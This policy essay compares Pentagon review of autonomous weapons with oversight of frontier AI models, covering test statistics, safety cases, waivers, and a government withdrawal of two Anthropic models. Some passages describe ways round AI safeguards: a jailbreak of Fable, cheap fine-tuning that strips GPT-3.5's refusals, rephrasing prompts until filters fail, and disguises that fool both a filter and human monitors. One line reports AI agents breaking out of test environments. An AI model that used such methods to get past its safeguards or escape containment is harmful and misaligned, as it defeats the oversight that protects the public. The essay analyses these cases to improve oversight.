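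The review's AI criterion depends on guidance outside the directive. Reviewers must check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the ethical principles and with a 2022 plan for "responsible AI" with 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon was carrying out that plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes an approach in which a central office writes the guidance and the military services and agencies apply it.

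GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025. NPR and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) give most of the other results.

| Finding | Projects or organisations, out of ten |
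|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had requirements that were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether the system would be continuously monitored after deployment | 3 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in their guidance | 7 |

The four projects that reported no known risks may deserve more attention than the six that reported some, because a team that looks for risks in a new military system will usually find them. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because monitoring is one of the senior review's conditions for fielding. But not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

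GAO warns against generalising from ten cases when the Pentagon has reported 378. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, finding three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI posts. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The senior reviewers are supposed to check weapons against the department's plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026.

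Air Force respondents told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The directive calls for technology that relevant staff can audit and explain as thoroughly as the consequences of a mistake warrant. A service can hardly meet that requirement if the supplier won't show it how the model was made.

Officials can also change the guidance without amending the directive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy redefined responsible AI to favour models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. EconoTimes reports that he told the digital office to align existing AI policy with the strategy. If officials rewrite the 2022 plan accordingly, a weapon that would have failed the AI criterion in 2025 might pass it in 2027.

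### What a numerical criterion would demand

Suppose the Pentagon did set a figure, and a weapon had to attack the wrong target in fewer than 1% of engagements. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without any failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance can be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

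With *p* at 1%, the smallest *n* that works is 299.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At 20 trials per working day, 299 trials take three weeks and 30,000 take about six years. One failure raises the number needed for the 1% standard from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628.

This kind of test often rejects weapons that meet the requirement. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. To have about a three-in-four chance of passing, a weapon would need a true failure rate of 0.1%.

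Civil aviation has far stricter numerical standards than these. The usual limit for a failure that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. They can't do the same for a target recogniser, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and a backup copy of the same program would make the same mistake.

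#### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the weapon will meet, which a test range seldom provides. Suppose testers fly 30 trials at each of ten sites and see no failures. If the background determines whether the recogniser works, the 300 trials have tested only ten backgrounds. Ten successes out of ten only rule out a failure rate above about 26%.

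A weapon's measured failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. A munition might pick the wrong target in 0.1% of attacks in clear air and 5% in smoke. If a tenth of the test flights are in smoke, its average failure rate is 0.59%, which meets the 1% standard. In a battle where half the attacks are in smoke, the same munition would fail 2.55% of the time, even though the test result was correct for the conditions on the range.

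#### An enemy who looks for failures

An adaptive enemy causes a deeper problem, because random trials measure how often a weapon meets its weaknesses by chance. Suppose a certain pattern of painted stripes always makes the munition mistake a bus for a tank, and a similar pattern appears by chance in one scene in 100,000. In 30,000 trials, testers would have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. An enemy who captures a munition and finds the pattern could paint it wherever it would do the most damage, and the failure rate in those places would be close to 100%.

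Nobody could have predicted this from ordinary trials, however many were run. A team of testers paid to find such tricks might have, but they would report something like "six people with full access searched for two months and found four tricks" rather than a percentage. Someone then has to decide whether that is reassuring.

Failure counts are still useful for rejecting weapons. A munition that hits the wrong vehicle in five of 100 trials where no one is trying to fool it is unlikely to do better against an enemy who is.

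#### The same arithmetic for AI models

Testing a language model is far cheaper than testing a munition. A company can put 30,000 dangerous questions to a chatbot overnight, so it can feasibly test for a failure rate as low as 0.01%. But the model will get far more use than any munition. If it receives a million malicious requests a year and its filters miss 0.01%, it will answer 100 of them a year. Users can also rephrase a question until it works and share the wording, much as the enemy can copy the painted stripes.

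### What makes risk acceptable in AI frameworks

European regulators ask AI developers to set their own pass marks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and requires developers to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

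A developer must define these tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier the model has not reached. It must then explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code uses the same kind of adjectives as the directive, requiring "appropriate" tiers and an "appropriate" margin, but a developer must commit in writing to what those adjectives mean. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold, which gives a regulator something definite to watch for.

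Company frameworks vary considerably in how definite they are. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no acceptable probability. California's SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but lets developers decide how to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Google DeepMind's announcement of its September 2025 framework referred to reducing risks to "manageable levels". These phrases are similar to the language of Directive 3000.09.

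xAI, the developer of Grok, took the opposite approach in August 2025. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Anyone with the test questions can check these criteria, which is more than can be said for "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lies in 49% of such cases would pass. Precision evidently doesn't make a standard strict, though it does let outsiders see how lenient it is.

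### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook recommends a similar argument, called an assurance case, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case before some releases.

The developer starts with a claim, for example that releasing a certain model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It then divides the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, such as that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and that staff who monitor accounts catch 90% of the users who get past it. Together, these two safeguards would let through 0.1%.

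Reviewers of a safety case have to look for flaws in its argument, not just compare a result with a pass mark. This argument has a serious flaw, because the 0.1% figure is right only if the two safeguards fail independently. If a disguise that fools the filter also fools the staff, nearly all of the 1% that gets past the filter could get past the staff too, which is almost ten times what the developer claimed. A pass mark for each safeguard would not have revealed this problem, since both measurements could still be accurate.

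People can write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that this safety case was full of errors and that a proper one would have exposed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

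A safety case can also go out of date. Any argument that relied on Anthropic's blocking software would have been wrong for the eleven months that a gap in the blocking went unnoticed. The directive requires monitoring after fielding, which deals with this risk better than a one-time argument does.

### Is vague wording a fault?

At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. An interceptor protecting a ship from missiles has seconds to act and few objects nearby that it could hit by mistake, while a munition searching for tanks has half an hour and may be flying over a town. A rule strict enough for the munition could prevent the interceptor from firing in time to save the ship.

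Fixed numbers also become outdated. In 2012, the year of the first directive, the winning program in the best-known image recognition contest left the right label out of its five guesses for about 15% of pictures. Three years later, the winner did so for under 4%. An accuracy requirement that was demanding in 2012 would have been lenient before the directive was first revised.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the same critique, argues that the policy could make these weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them.

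A weapon with no legal review, or no way for an operator to switch it off, fails on the facts alone. But a competent programme can easily meet these requirements, and a well-documented weapon with mediocre target recognition could meet all of them. Whether it passed would depend on what the officials in office at the time thought acceptable. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who shares that view could approve a weapon that a more cautious predecessor would have refused, and both decisions would comply with the directive.

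The critics' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", has much the same problem. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official said the drafters removed "control" from one passage partly because it had raised questions about what the word meant. People could ask the same about "appropriate". The critics' proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is stronger, because reviewers could usually check compliance from a weapon's design and list of targets without interpreting words like "meaningful" or "appropriate".

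### Criteria that developers state in advance

A middle course would have the developer propose a pass mark before formal development and the reviewers decide whether it is good enough. For the munition that searches a box on a map for one model of tank, the developer might propose:

- no wrong targets in 300 trials, with five at each of 60 different sites
- a month in which an outside team tries to fool the munition, after which the developer must fix or restrict every case where it succeeded
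- an operator who can stop an attack within ten seconds in 95% of attempts

The reviewers could then argue about a specific failure rate. If the Army expects to fire 2,000 of these munitions in a war, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 20 attacks on the wrong vehicles. The reviewers might insist on 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials to demonstrate, or allow the munition only where there are no civilians. The design would still be cheap to change at that point, and a service that had agreed to a figure would find it hard to redefine "acceptable" after a bad test.

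The parties would also have to settle in advance what happens after a bad result. Suppose the plan was 299 trials, the munition fails once, and the developer asks to continue to 473. Each test is sound by itself, but the second chance gives a weapon with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. With enough extra chances, almost any weapon would pass eventually.

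The xAI example suggests that some developers would propose criteria that are far too easy, so reviewers need enough expertise to reject them. That expertise would be hard for three busy officials to have, but testers in the directive's working group could advise them. Developers may also optimize for the test and neglect everything else. The manual's independent data would help, because developers can know the required score without seeing the questions.

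Anthropic said it dropped prespecified tests because they can miss new risks, and that is the best argument against this approach. A list of criteria that the Army agreed in 2026 might well omit a trick that an enemy invents in 2028. Reviewers can guard against this by treating the stated criteria as a minimum, so that a weapon that met them could still fail because of a problem nobody had foreseen. Developers would have less certainty than under a fixed list, but more than they have under the present wording.

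A numerical threshold also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Anthropic's policy had none for a case like METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, whose confidence interval included the threshold. A safety margin like the one in the European Code could provide one, for instance by treating the rate of progress as doubled once the top of the interval reached 2. Under that rule, METR's estimate would have counted as a doubling, and the only remaining question would have been how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

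## Who can say no, who can waive the review, and when it must be repeated

A review standard is useful only if somebody can stop a system that fails it. At the Pentagon, three named officials have that power. People disagree about whether the U.S. government has the same power over civilian AI.

### Does the US government license AI models?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, in which companies need the government's consent in practice although no law requires it. The White House has not published its rules, so it is unclear which models they cover, who has seen them, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner, who works for a think tank often critical of the Trump administration, argues the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center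 for American Progress.

The system began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners are organisations that the government helps to select and that get a model early, so the government's access can begin well before the public release.

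The order therefore relies on a capability threshold that outsiders can't read, and a developer finds out whether its model is above it by asking. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

#### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted partners, for cyber defence.

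At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), and gave it 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

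The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way of wording requests that got round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could help to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that older and weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one example of an attack. If so, the withdrawal did little for security. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it had a commercial interest in the result because two of its most valuable products were switched off.

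The government let Mythos return first, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

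Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without first consulting the public. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The legal basis is plausible but uncertain, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, evidently because its members doubted that existing law covered it.

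#### The government's denial

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

Officials reject that description. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and the administration calls the order's provisions voluntary. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* quotes the outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying, "There will not be an FDA for AI". The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, has to approve a new drug before anyone may sell it.

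The denial is accurate about the order. As Just Security points out, the administration couldn't lawfully have used an order to create a mandatory licence without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. The denial is less convincing about the June letter, which legally required a licence if Rozenshtein has identified the right regulations.

OpenAI's change of plan is the best evidence for Conner's view. A company can legally refuse a request to delay, but refusing is much harder when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. Critics on the right had the same worry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime". Lawfare reports that Sacks had raised this concern in May, when the White House called off an earlier signing of the order about three hours before the ceremony.

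The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but told a handful of companies that it would not publish it, according to Semafor. Companies that haven't been briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

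The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because the model ran on computers that the company controlled or rented. Nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exemption may still be reasonable if it covers only weak models, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the framework's text.

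The Pentagon's review is vaguely worded but still more predictable than the Commerce Department's action on Anthropic. The Pentagon's directive names the officials, lists what they must verify and tells developers when to seek review. Anthropic's models were already on sale when the Commerce Department acted, and Rozenshtein calls the department's letter "standardless". He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued only days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

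### Who can refuse

All three Pentagon officials have to approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it. In the Department of Defense flow chart, a review that doesn't end in approval leads to a box marked "Do not develop or field the system."

But the three officials all work under the Secretary of Defense, whose department wants the weapon. One of them also runs military research (at the first review) or purchasing (at the second). They are independent mainly in that none of them manages the weapon's programme. An under secretary who refused a weapon the Secretary had publicly promised would take a career risk.

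AI companies also have difficulty making reviewers independent. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Its members are not executives, so they are somewhat more independent of the product than the Pentagon's reviewers are of a weapon. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but doesn't approve individual models.

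In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

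Anthropic compared the METR staff it hosted to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop doing something, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. They can embarrass the company, which may change its mind, but they can't hold back a model.

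| Who reviews | Who controls their position | What they can do about an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pentagon officials | The President and the Secretary of Defense | Refuse approval |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | Delay a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's board | Stop development or release |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic grants the access | Publish, with narrow redactions |
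| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Their own organisations, but OpenAI grants the access | Publish, with redactions and possible delays |
| Commerce Department | The President | Restrict foreign access, which in June took two models away from everyone |

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The first auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. A company that hires its own auditor can also usually replace it.

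Access to information and the authority to stop a system are evidently hard to combine. METR has a great deal of access but cannot stop a model, while the Commerce Department stopped two models on the basis of one disputed report. The Pentagon's review combines the two, because the three officials can refuse a weapon and demand its test results. Its weakness is that nobody outside the department takes part.

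### What approval before development would mean for AI

For a large AI model, the nearest equivalent of the Pentagon's first gate is the decision to start the main training run. By then the developer has usually trained smaller models to test its methods, much as a weapons programme has built prototypes, but has not yet spent most of the money.

Reviewers at that point couldn't judge what the finished model would be able to do. They could judge the preparations:

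- whether the developer can protect the model from theft from the first day of training
- which tests it will run, and at what points during training
- which results would make it pause
- who in the company may use unfinished versions, and for what

Reviewers can hold the developer to the second item. In a 100-day run with a test every 25 days, a bad result at the first test would leave three-quarters of the computing unused. If the developer tests only at the end, it will have used all of it before learning of a problem, and a refusal at that point costs the developer the most money.

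Requiring approval before training also has drawbacks. Developers often continue training an existing model, so it may be unclear when "development" began. A company could call a training run an experiment and then extend it. Reviewers would also rarely have grounds to refuse, because a model that doesn't exist yet has no test results. Requiring developers to submit a notice with a plan might achieve nearly as much as formal approval, with much less burden.

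The June order lets developers ask the government about models "under development", so officials could in principle hear about a model before its training ends. But developers have no duty to ask.

#### Use before release

A review held just before public release misses everything the company has already done with the model. Staff may have used it for months to write code, run experiments and train its successor. The dangers of automated research arise mostly at this stage. METR could see the acceleration at Anthropic clearly only after adding models the public didn't have. Spies can also steal a model before it is released.

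The directive deals with this problem better than most AI rules do because it counts even a prototype as fielded once troops can use it in operations. An equivalent AI rule would require the second review when employees start using a model for real work, even if customers never get it. Testing in a sealed environment could continue without approval, as it does for weapons.

The Pentagon has not applied the same logic to its own AI software. Basumallik and colleagues describe a law that requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the law excludes systems still in research or testing. They point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

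California's SB 53 goes a little further for private companies. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries inform officials but don't give them the power to stop anything. After this year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for "greater visibility into internal deployments", mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate.

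### Waivers for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the Pentagon's review, and with it the reviewers' veto. Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request a waiver. The military service that wants the weapon can't apply directly, so it has to persuade one of the four. The directive doesn't define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to carry out the missed review later.

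A waiver lifts only the requirement for the three approvals and for the points that the officials verify. The directive's separate rules on testing, operator training and human judgment still apply, and so does the legal review. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 clause doesn't repeat this, but another paragraph requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The waiver therefore removes a check by senior people outside the programme that all this work was done properly.

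The waiver clause has a clear use in wartime. Suppose an enemy starts jamming the radio link to an army's drones, and engineers have a version that can find its targets without the link. If the senior review would take three months, soldiers might spend those months without air support. Without an exception, commanders would also be tempted to break the rule quietly, or to call the drone semi-autonomous to avoid review. With a waiver, a named official at least has to sign the decision, and Congress has to be told.

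However, officials are most likely to claim urgency when a weapon is about to see heavy use, perhaps near civilians, with little time for testing, which is also when a second opinion is most valuable. The word "urgent" does little to restrain a department whose January 2026 AI strategy includes the line "speed wins".

An expiry date on waivers would answer most of this objection. If a waiver lapsed after six months, the army could start using its drones at once while the three officials reviewed them. The officials would have better evidence than usual, since the weapon would already have a record in combat.

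### When safeguards depend on rivals

AI companies have written their own exceptions. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had one that closely resembled the Pentagon's. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the company might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

Later exceptions were about competition. Under the policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. An exception is less necessary under the current policy, since crossing a threshold no longer stops development by itself.

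OpenAI's 2025 framework still allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its precautions would protect society effectively only if other developers took similar ones.

| | Pentagon waiver | OpenAI's clause |
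|---|---|---|
| What justifies it | An urgent military need | A competitor's release without comparable safeguards |
| Who decides | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, at a reviewer's request | OpenAI |
| What remains | Testing, training and legal review | Safeguards stricter than the competitor's |
| Who must hear of it | Congressional defence committees | The public |

The reasoning behind these clauses holds only in some cases. If anyone can already learn how to build a certain weapon from a rival's model, a second model that provides the same instructions adds little danger. But suppose five companies' models each refuse a dangerous request 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. Someone who tries one model succeeds 10% of the time, while someone who tries all five succeeds about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). Each extra model adds danger because none of the others reliably answers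 the request. A company should therefore be able to name the specific ability its rival has already released, and relax only the safeguards for that ability.

OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival usefully prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it also gives the least careful company a large influence on everyone else's standards. By contrast, when the Pentagon waives the review for one drone, no other programme gains a right to skip it.

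### Which changes call for a new review

The directive requires a modified version of an approved weapon to go through both stages of review again if it differs substantially in any of five respects, because the original approval no longer covers it.

| What changes | The munition that searches for tanks | An AI model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | New target recognition software | A retrained or fine-tuned model |
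| Missions | It starts attacking supply lines | A coding assistant starts approving loans |
| Environments | It moves from desert to city | An agent moves from a test copy to the live database |
| Targets | Trucks join its list of targets | An agent gets access to a new group of people's accounts |
| Countermeasures | The enemy learns to build better decoys | Users learn a new jailbreak |

A general update to a model changes the algorithm, but it is hard to judge whether the change is substantial. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on special examples, may change the mission as well. If the payroll firm gives its agent a new tool, such as a password for the bank, the agent's environment and targets change even though the model stays the same. The directive's list would cover this change, but a rule triggered only by training would miss it.

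Whether a change falls outside the original approval depends on how broadly the reviewers worded that approval. If they approved an agent that "corrects payroll records", giving it the bank password clearly needs a new review. It may not if they approved one that "supports the finance department", so developers will ask for the broader wording.

The directive compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the version just before the modification. This matters for software that changes often. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by 5% together raise it by 63%, although no single update looks important.

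Frequent updates would also overwhelm the reviewers if each needed a full review. With weekly updates and three weeks per review, one team would face 156 weeks of work a year. The directive avoids this by treating smaller changes separately. After a weapon passes its first operational tests, testers check that each later change hasn't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where they can. An AI developer could do the same after every update and save the full review for substantial changes.

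The last of the five changes has a gap, because the rule applies to modified versions of a weapon and an enemy can invent a new decoy without anyone modifying the weapon. An unmodified weapon depends on the directive's monitoring, which can lead to more testing but doesn't automatically send the weapon back to the three officials. Fable was in a similar position. The model had been on sale for three days when the government acted on the jailbreak, and neither side had a rule for how serious a jailbreak had to be to reopen the question. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find.

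#### The European rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the model with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the line is 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take

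6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

which is one 50,000th of that amount. Yet a small modification can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and it then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. The European line is easy to check, but a modification that cheap would never come near it.

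The original developer has broader duties. The Commission treats the developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's life, so the developer's obligations continue through every update. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the developer should also revise its risk report if new training, new tools or more computation per answer materially change what the model can do. These conditions are similar to the first and third conditions in the directive.

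A system on the AI Act's high-risk list needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A developer that describes its likely updates in advance can make them later without a new assessment. Pentagon reviewers could do the same, for example by approving a munition together with a stated range of future software changes.

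Companies have tried fixed intervals too. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The time limit was a sensible addition because many small changes can matter together.

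### What the fiscal 2027 defence bill would change

The Pentagon's rules on approval, waivers and repeat reviews all come from a directive, which the department can rewrite on its own. Both chambers of Congress considered putting rules on autonomous weapons into the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027.

The House version leaves most of the drafting to the Pentagon. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, it would give the department a year after the bill becomes law to update its policy, compared with 90 days in the President's June memorandum. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

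The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in the draft it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing senior review into law and add criteria for testing. Weapons would need a way for operators to step in, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

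| | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | The Pentagon decides its form when it updates the policy | Becomes law |
| Human role | Named people responsible for each use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with required controls |
| Testing | Less detailed | Stated criteria, overseen by the Pentagon's operational test office |

The Senate's criteria would depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds. A legal duty to test realistically against a clever enemy would have little effect if the office couldn't afford the testers.

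The Senate text also doesn't mention waivers. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the current waiver would survive, since an official can't normally set aside a requirement in a statute unless the statute allows it. If Congress wrote the review into law without addressing emergencies, it might create the rigid rule that the waiver was meant to avoid. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could keep a power to deviate from the rules and let a detailed law expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit it.

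Congress had not finished the bill by 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still weighing stricter export controls on AI chips as part of it. The final provisions on autonomous weapons could differ considerably from both drafts.
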